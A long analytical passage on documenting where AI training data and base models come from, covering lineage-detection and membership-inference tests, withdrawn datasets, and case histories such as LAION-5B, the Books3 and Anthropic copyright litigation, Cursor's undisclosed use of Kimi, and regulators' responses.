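*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest thing to a field experiment. The team chose 42 popular models that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each, which took 40 minutes on average. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the week after. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models that didn't get new cards.

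In the second batch, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (margin of error 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only the second batch showed a clear increase. The second batch had 16 models, so a few popular ones could have produced much of the increase.

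The experiment also provides little evidence about provenance. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and covered much more than origin, so the usage instructions may have attracted people. A developer who avoids a model after reading where its data came from would lower the number of downloads. To find out whether origin matters, researchers would need to give similar models cards that differ only in their description of the data.

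Developers' own accounts suggest that at least some of them ignore licence restrictions they know about. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 14 online discussions in which people asked whether they could use models trained on non-commercial data. One reply said that more or less everyone assumes data licences don't apply to the resulting models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". These discussions are anecdotal, but they show that a clear record doesn't help if developers think it has no legal force.

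### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

The discussions come from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), a study of what happens to controversial datasets after release. The researchers examined 946 papers that cited any of three collections of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. After criticism, the creators of two collections had withdrawn them in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, surveillance-style video of people on Duke University's campus.

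Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, though some of these projects probably began before the withdrawal. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a related blog post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after June 2019, many of them at leading conferences.

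MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing sites, and five derived datasets still contained its images. The researchers also found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but developers stated this in just three of the repositories. The other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

When the creators took down the datasets' websites, they also removed the official copies of the licences. Microsoft explained the removal by saying that "the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using the data. Someone who found a derived dataset in 2020 could easily have missed both the original restriction and the reason for the withdrawal.

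By contrast, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets, including these two, and found no machine-learning systems that used them. The results probably differ because the documentation for a model trained on a cleaned or cropped version may give only that version's name, so a search for the original name misses it. Peng and colleagues first listed the derivatives and then searched for those.

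*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that datasets still often remain in use after their creators withdraw them, including in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends leaving a notice where the dataset used to be. Papers with Code did this for Tiny Images, an image collection whose creators withdrew it over offensive labels. Such a notice does not reach people who download a derivative under another name.

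### What an honest developer can pass on

Suppose the firm in the bicycle example downloaded its workshop manuals as a dataset from Hugging Face. The uploader had labelled the dataset MIT, though the manuals' publisher allowed only non-commercial use. AB 2013 requires the firm to say who owns its data and whether it is under copyright. If the firm relies on the label, it will name the wrong owner or the wrong terms in good faith. If the dataset card doesn't list sources, the firm can truthfully name the dataset, which tells the public very little.

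A heavier fine might make the firm investigate before it downloads, but it wouldn't fix the uploader's mistake. Investigating can work: the Data Provenance Initiative's auditors found licences for more than half of the datasets that had none on the hosting sites. That took a team that included legal experts, which a small firm can't afford for every dataset. It also depended on the datasets' creators having stated their terms somewhere, and checking can't recover a source that the person who collected the data never wrote down.

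Origin records would improve more if dataset makers had to keep them, or if hosting sites required them. Neither the EU's rules nor AB 2013 requires this of dataset makers that don't also build models, or of sites that only host other people's work. Hugging Face already uses the base-model label to work out how two models are related. It could also copy the base model's licence onto the derived model's page and ask uploaders to explain any change, or warn them when a dataset's makers have withdrawn it.

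If a label is compulsory, an uploader in a hurry could write "unknown" or pick the first option on the list, and one with something to hide could name a different base model. Detecting the false name would require testing the model itself, because the card alone wouldn't reveal it.

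## Laboratory tests of whether false origin claims can be detected

Researchers can usually tell which base model an openly released fine-tune was built on, even if its developer names the wrong one. They can seldom tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. Even if it was, the weights don't show whether the developer bought or pirated the document.

### Which model a model descends from

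#### Comparing weights

When a developer trains a model from scratch, the software first fills it with random numbers. Fine-tuning starts from another model's finished weights and usually changes them only a little. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this difference to test whether two models had separate random starts:

1. Take the same layer from each model. It contains thousands of small computing units, numbered in an arbitrary order.
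2. Pair the units of one layer with those of the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible.
3. Compare their numbers. If the models are related, unit 17 usually pairs with unit 17. If they had separate starts, it could pair with any unit.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce such close agreement. This probability is the p-value.
5. Repeat for every layer and combine the results.

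Researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. The test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values far too small for the results to be chance. It also did not flag two models as related when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starts. If a developer trained the model in one of the usual ways, the p-values are exact, so an auditor can choose the false-positive rate.

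One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. That is slightly above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as a provider. So traces of a base model can survive changes large enough to create a legal duty to name it.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that needs only a laptop. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In a test of 15 models, each compared with eight possible parents, the tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. This is encouraging, but even a tool with a false-positive rate of almost 3% would have a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 107 independent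 comparisons.

Showing that two models are related doesn't show which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third model from the same family to infer the order. Two fine-tunes of one parent usually change its weights in unrelated directions, but when measured from one of the fine-tunes, the parent and the other fine-tune lie in partly the same direction. Using this pattern, the researchers correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child comparisons in a collection of 176 models.

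#### Comparing answers

Many companies don't release their weights, so an outsider can only send the model questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Choose a suspected parent and several control models that are unrelated to the suspect.
2. Give all of them the same few thousand short prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
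3. Record the first token each model produces.
4. Count how often the suspect agrees with the suspected parent and with each control.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

For example, a suspect model might agree with its supposed parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. That gap is far too large to be chance, but something other than descent, such as similar training data, could still cause it.

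In trials on more than 600 models, the test detected 80% to 90% of derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Sending more prompts caught more derivatives but also produced more false positives, because the test picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more than the number of prompts. With only four controls, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct.

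Later trials of the same test gave very different results. Li and colleagues found that it detected 146 of 160 derivatives and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. But Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that it detected only 19% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their trial included unrelated models that closely resembled each other, and suspected derivatives that answered in a chat format while the supposed parent completed raw text. When they gave every model raw text, the best of the older tests detected 82%.

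Stemma, the researchers' own test, checks whether a suspect model derives from a parent model by looking for shared mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the parent consistently gives wrong answers that unrelated models usually don't give. Across 770 pairs of models, it caught 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes, and testing a suspect took 38 seconds. The researchers warn against using the result as the only basis for an accusation.

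The original developer can get stronger evidence from its records of the order of its training examples. Models tend to memorize later examples better than earlier ones, and a fine-tune inherits this pattern from its base model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 fine-tunes predicted their base model's later examples better than its earlier ones. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. Unlike a comparison of answers, this test doesn't confuse descent with similar training data, because the order in which one developer shuffled its examples doesn't affect an unrelated model.

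Most of these error rates apply only when nobody is trying to hide the model's ancestry. Some tests are more robust than others, but a determined developer could probably weaken any of them, so a match is better evidence of shared ancestry than the lack of one is of independence. Distillation, in which a model is trained from scratch on another model's answers, is a separate problem. The new model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that distillation leaves no trace that their tool can detect.

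### What a small error rate does to honest developers

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 50 are undisclosed derivatives, using a test that catches 90% of these derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. The test will flag 45 models correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its flags will be false.

The regulator could run a second test, with the same error rates, on the flagged models and accuse only the developers whose models fail both. The table gives the average results.

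| Screening method | True accusations | False accusations | Derivatives missed | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 47.5 | 5 | 49% |
| Two independent tests | 40.5 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 94% |
| Two tests that share half their false alarms | 40.5 | 24.9 | 9.5 | 62% |

A second test helps most if its errors differ from the first test's. Two tests that both compare models' answers may wrongly flag the same model because it was trained on similar data. Comparing weights would be a better second test, if the regulator can get the weights.

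A credible complaint can replace a first test. If half of the models that receive complaints are undisclosed derivatives, about 95% of the accusations based on a single test of those models will be correct.

Some recent tests have false-positive rates much lower than 5%. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, the regulator would make about 46 true accusations and probably no false ones. At Stemma's rates, it would make about 44 true accusations and 10 false ones. But these rates are for comparing a model with one suspected parent. If the regulator compared every model with 20 possible parents, a 1% false-positive rate per comparison could become 18% per model, or about 173 false accusations.

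### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine, from a model's behaviour, whether a given text was in its training data. The usual method measures how well the model predicts each successive token in the text. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better, but they also predict simple or formulaic text well even if they haven't seen it.

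This confusion inflated the results of earlier research. Several studies compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017, which the models had seen, with pages from after 2023, which they hadn't, so a test could do well by recognising old pages. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the best tests picked the training text about 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

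#### One document

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much trace one document leaves in a model trained on it. They used OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the last stage of training. They then compared the new model with the institute's original, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

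When the researchers inserted a document once and the model had not seen it before, that document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. However, the gain varied too much to identify individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, comparing the new model with another model caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Tests that examined the new model alone caught at most 1.6%.

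A refined calculation raised the rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised it to 31.4%, mostly because of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Repetition also raised the rate, which for scientific papers was 6% after one copy, 41% after four and 79% after eight. A much-copied book is therefore easier to detect than an obscure forum post. Later training also overwrites the traces, so documents inserted early in the final stage kept at most about a fifth of their measured effect by the end.

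Even these results depend on having a version of the same model that hasn't trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can calculate the risk of a false accusation without knowing how that version would behave. Banaei and colleagues had one because the institute published everything, but the owner of the bicycle forum can't get one for a commercial chatbot.

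#### A whole collection

Small traces are easier to detect when combined across many documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. By the same formula, a little over 30 pairs would cut that risk to 0.1%. An auditor who had only a published earlier version of the model, instead of its near-twin, would need 87 pairs even to keep the risk at 5%.

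The test needs the unseen text in each pair because training on some scientific papers also made papers the model had never seen easier for it to predict. That effect was almost twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. Without matched unseen texts, the forum's owner could wrongly accuse a company that had trained on other bicycle forums. The owner would need similar posts that had never been online, and few forums keep any.

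#### Planted markers and long quotations

An owner who plans ahead can avoid this problem. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. It later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. The chance of the real number ranking in the top 1,000 by luck is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Anyone can calculate this chance without knowing how the model was trained, because the publisher chose the number at random.

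Owners can also hide the marker in the wording. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner rephrases each document several ways, publishes one version and later tests whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the others. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports reliable detection on four base models. That result is for data used in fine-tuning, where a dataset makes up a larger share of the training data than it would in pretraining.

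Markers can't help with books that developers have already copied. For those, the best evidence available to outsiders is a model reproducing a long, distinctive passage word for word, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Most texts don't leave evidence this strong. Even a perfect quotation shows only that the passage was somewhere in the training data, perhaps in a copy on another website.

### Checks that need the developer's help

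A developer could settle many of these questions by keeping records that others can verify. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a signed log of the whole training run. At each step, their software records fingerprints of the weights and the data, and occasionally repeats a step to check that the result matches the log. A verifier can then ask whether the developer used a particular text, without learning the training method. The log protects most fully when the verifier can also see the training data.

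In a trial on a model with two billion parameters, the log increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the same overhead applied to a much larger model, a 100-day run would take up to 119 days. The developer has to start the log before training, so it can't certify models that have already been trained. The log also records only which data was used, so if the developer labelled a pirated book as licensed, the log would keep the false label.

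Zero-knowledge proofs are a more private alternative. They show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Proving a large model's entire training this way still takes too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own proof needs less computation and takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations it covers. It certifies how well the finished model performs on texts an auditor chooses, but not what the model was trained on.

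Secure hardware can also certify that a computer ran a particular program. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside the most widely available kind of secure hardware is often impractical.

The simplest check is to let a trusted verifier inspect the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that developers give a verifier their training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. This requires little change to training beyond fixing and saving some settings, but it reveals the developer's trade secrets to the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers rerunning the whole training unworkable, partly because developers probably wouldn't give the verifier their data and weights.

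A court may be able to overcome that reluctance, because the publishers suing Meta can already demand documents. An expert with a complete copy of the data could search it for a book's text, which would be far cheaper and more reliable than membership inference. The expert would still have to show that the copy was complete. Intermediate versions of the model would help, because they provide the close comparison that outsiders lack.

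### Which false statements someone could catch today

| False statement | Who could catch it | Access needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We trained this open model from scratch" | Researchers, rivals or a regulator | The weights of both models | Strong |
| "Our chatbot isn't built on that model" | The original developer or an auditor | Many answers from the chatbot, and the suspected parent | Often good, but needs a second source |
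| "We didn't train on another model's answers" | A court or regulator | The developer's records, or the other company's customer logs | Depends on the records |
| "We didn't use this article" | Its owner, in unusual cases | A long quotation from the model, or a planted marker | Strong if found, but usually absent |
| "We didn't use this archive" | An owner with markers or matched unseen texts | The model's token probabilities, which a chatbot may not provide | Moderate to strong |
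| "We had a licence for this book" | The rightsholder, a court or a regulator | Contracts and download records | Strong if the records survive |

Current laws mostly require statements about training data, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. Neither the EU nor California requires every fine-tuner to name the base model. For openly released models, that requirement would be much easier to enforce.

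## Case histories: what AI developers did when origins became known

Researchers, authors and software users have found out several times where a developer's data or base model came from. Some developers then deleted files or bought new data, while others only changed what they told the public. Most of these discoveries did not result from a disclosure law, but they show how developers behave once the origins are known.

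### LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset listing 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone could download the list and check it.

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's dataset for links to child sexual abuse material. He used LAION's own safety ratings to pick out the riskiest links, then ran software that compares images with a database of known abuse material. He found 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to such material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Many links no longer worked, so the number at the time of release was probably higher.

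LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, just as Thiel's report came out. In August 2024 it reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, after working with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada to remove 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.5 million. This changed LAION's own copy of the data, but not the copies developers had already downloaded or the models they had already trained.

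Thiel had also recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, the company that published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face eight months later, after other users had made their own copies. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model.

The audit was possible because LAION had published its list. Image companies that kept their training data secret could not be audited this way, though they may well have collected some of the same images. A developer that compared how LAION and these companies fared that year could reasonably conclude that publishing a dataset is risky.

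### Books3 and the pirate libraries

Books3 is a collection of about 197,000 books in plain text. The programmer Shawn Presser released it in 2020 to give small developers something like the undisclosed book collections that OpenAI used. The copies came from Bibliotik, a private pirate site. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, included Books3 in its dataset the Pile and said so in the accompanying paper. Meta then named Books3 as training data in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model.

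No law required Presser, EleutherAI or Meta to disclose where their data came from. In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta and cited the company's paper on the first Llama model as evidence. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

Meta must have written most of the second paper before the lawsuit, so the suit itself probably doesn't explain why the company disclosed less. Meta may have feared being sued, since artists and programmers had already sued other AI companies, or it may have wanted to keep its methods from competitors. Either way, it changed its wording but apparently didn't become more cautious about its sources. Documents from the case later showed that Meta had also downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library.

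In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on fair use, largely because the authors suing the company had presented too little evidence that training on their books harmed the market for their work. A Danish anti-piracy group had already persuaded the main website hosting Books3 to remove it, though copies still circulate.

#### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic's use of pirated books became public through a lawsuit. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024, and Judge William Alsup described its conduct in a June 2025 ruling. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror, in 2022. In 2024 it began buying printed books instead, often second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

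Alsup treated these activities separately:

| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling |
|---|---|
| Trained models on the authors' books | Fair use |
| Bought printed books and scanned them to replace the paper copies | Fair use |
| Downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library | Not fair use |

Under this ruling the training was lawful, but Anthropic was still liable for how it had acquired the pirated books and faced a trial over damages. It then settled, and people often wrongly describe the settlement as a payment for AI training.

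In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees. It also agreed to destroy the files downloaded from the two pirate libraries, except any it had a legal duty to preserve. It did not have to delete or retrain any models. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Anthropic said the settlement would resolve the authors' "remaining legacy claims".

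The sum is nearly four times the $400 million that the hypothetical developer in the earlier cost model risked paying. Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for far less, under $10 million at an assumed $20 each, plus the cost of scanning them.

Good records made the company's position worse. Alsup let authors sue as a group over the books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, partly because those libraries' catalogues made it possible to identify the titles. He didn't allow a group claim over Books3, whose records were much poorer. A developer that wants to limit its liability could conclude from this that it should keep poor records.

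Anthropic is one of the clearest examples of a developer changing how it obtains data, in this case books. But the change began months before the authors sued and before California passed AB 2013. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". The legal risk was copyright liability, and nobody outside the company yet knew about the downloads.

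A disclosure law like AB 2013 might have revealed the downloads sooner if the description of sources had been honest and specific enough to name LibGen. A description as general as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic posted in January 2026 would not have revealed them.

### Cursor and Kimi

Anysphere, the American company behind the popular coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without saying in the launch post which model it was built on. A developer called Fynn then noticed an internal label in a response from Cursor's servers. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, the label referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

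Cursor confirmed within days that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base model and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the launch post had left Kimi out and said the company would be clearer about provenance in future announcements.

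In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor had permission to use the model even though it hadn't disclosed it.

Kimi's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The commercial partnership may have had different terms, so the missing credit doesn't prove that Cursor broke the licence.

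The embarrassment led Cursor to make a promise about future announcements, but Cursor kept the same base model. It released Composer 2.5 in May, and Digital Applied identified Kimi K2.5 as the foundation the same day.

#### Would the law have required it?

If Robinson's figures are right, a quarter of the computation came from Kimi and three quarters from Cursor, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. Under the EU's rule for modified models, the threshold for becoming a provider is one third of the original model's computation, and Cursor used about nine times that amount. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor had to name Kimi under "Model dependencies" on the day it put the model on the EU market.

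Robinson gave the figures to show how much of Composer 2 was Cursor's own work. Under the EU's rule, the same figures strengthen Cursor's duty to name the base model. A company that had done much less of its own training, and so depended more on Kimi, would have had no duty to name it.

The AI Office couldn't yet impose fines in March 2026. The information came out because a user looked closely at a server's response, and a more careful engineer could have removed the label.

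### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute between Huawei and its critics is much less clear. On 30 June 2025 Huawei openly released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

The paper made two main points, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business-news site TMTPost. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine how a model relates the words in a text to each other. It also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

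Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had made its own innovations in the model's architecture and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

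The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei more or less admits. It is only weak evidence that Huawei reused the weights, because a developer can borrow the code that runs a model and still train the model from scratch.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to interpret. It means little unless we know how high unrelated models score on the same test, and it shouldn't be read as a probability. The two models also differ in size and design, which makes it harder to match them part by part. Researchers have since developed lineage tests with measured error rates, and Huawei's weights are public, so an independent team could test the claim better.

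The accusation came from an anonymous writer who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. A few days after the first post, another anonymous writer, who claimed to have worked on Pangu, made similar allegations without offering proof that outsiders could check.

Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could have built on it legally if it kept the required notices. The accusation, which didn't come from Alibaba, threatened Huawei's reputation, above all its claim to have trained a large model from scratch on its own chips. Huawei denied the accusation and announced no change to its models or practices, though if the denial is true, it had nothing to change.

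### The House report on Chinese models

A month after Cursor's admission, the Republican chairs of two US House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) says they wrote first to Anysphere about Composer 2 and to Airbnb about Qwen. They later added DoorDash, the food-delivery company.

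Airbnb voluntarily disclosed that it used Qwen, and the chairs' letter from Congress quotes its public explanation that the model is "fast and cheap". Other companies that used Chinese models but kept quiet did not receive a letter. This difference in treatment may discourage companies from disclosing which models they use.

The report came out on 20 November 2026. In their foreword, the chairs warn that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products "without disclosing its origin" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They compare this with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They also argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

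IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of what the companies told investigators:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.
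- Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

Free models can be harder to trace than minerals. A company that buys tantalum leaves invoices, but one that downloads free weights may leave no record outside its own computers. The committees note that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

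Smalley (2026) asked the three companies for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and none immediately responded. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed for *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees don't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

#### What it would require

The chairs make 12 recommendations. The ones Smalley lists include a standard for where companies get their models and a bill of materials for AI. Others would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have Chinese models evaluated systematically, and fund an American effort to build open-weight alternatives. None is binding unless Congress or federal agencies act on it.

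If they did, the bill of materials would track a base model into the products built on it, which neither AB 2013 nor most of the EU's rules do. The ban would also give companies a strong reason to care which models their software contains. A federal contractor that found Qwen in its software would have to remove it or lose the work, whereas the minerals rule only requires companies to report.

That pressure would also give suppliers a reason to lie. Most models on Hugging Face are already listed without a base model, and a small firm selling software to a contractor could easily hide that its model began as Qwen. The ban would be easier to enforce for openly released models than for ones that a supplier runs on its own servers.

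It would also mean judging models by their country of origin. A contractor might drop a well-documented Chinese model for an American one whose developer discloses less about its data. This resembles the electronics industry's boycott of Congolese ore, which cost miners their income, though dropping a free model has no comparable effect.

### The British regulator's pledges

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the United Kingdom, consulted on generative AI in 2024. One of its executive directors said in a statement, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, that the ICO had found "a serious lack of transparency, especially in relation to training data" (Almond, 2024).

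In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of large models. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their UK market share, use of higher-risk training data and risk of breaking the rules. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten had made changes or committed to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

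The pledges came out of the supervision programme. Some coverage linked them to a call for evidence that the ICO opened on the same day, but that call is about AI agents and had not yet received any answers.

The companies promised clearer information about how they use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of their safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data while developing a model. Apple has said it will add details to its privacy documents about why it processes training data and what its filters exclude.

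Both examples are changes to documents. Apple's filters may be very good, but describing them doesn't remove anyone's data from a model. The tougher assessments could lead a company to change the data itself, if it assesses a safeguard honestly and finds that it doesn't work. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

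The ICO's demands go beyond disclosure. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), developers must also have a lawful basis for using personal data, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. But the ICO concedes that current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with UK data-protection law, which makes it difficult to order ten companies to comply. It has taken the problem to the government.

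The ICO had got more from companies earlier. Its *Millions of UK AI users* (January 2026) credits the regulator's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including a halt to some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. LinkedIn, for example, stopped training on British users' posts in September 2024 and resumed in November 2025, after giving users notice and a way to opt out. For over a year, this changed what data LinkedIn used, and it happened because the ICO could have ordered the company to stop.

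### Leaving Europe out

Several companies have kept models out of the European Union, a form of supplier exit. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for those models, which were part of Llama 3.2, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models. Meta put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

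Meta's dispute at the time was mainly over data protection. A month before the announcement, it had paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator objected.

Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea without explanation. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open its systems to rivals.

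None of these three companies cited the duty to describe training data as its reason. They made these decisions before that duty applied, though Meta and Tencent could anticipate it. Both have since published training-data summaries for some of their models, so the duty has not made either leave the EU altogether.

Excluding the EU in a licence can also move the disclosure duty to another company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider and would have to summarise training data it never saw.

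Some websites blocked AI crawlers because they had learned what AI companies were doing with their pages, before any law required those companies to disclose it. This was a change by the data sources rather than by the developers. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audited dataset licences, found in 2024 that at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, had become off limits within a single year because sites had told crawlers to stay away. Among the best-maintained sites in the dataset, the figure was at least 28%.

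### Developers who chose open data

A few developers avoid the problem by using material they can safely name. EleutherAI is the most interesting example, because it had put Books3 in the Pile. In June 2025 it and several partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text. They left out some sources because they couldn't be sure that whoever had applied the open licence had the right to.

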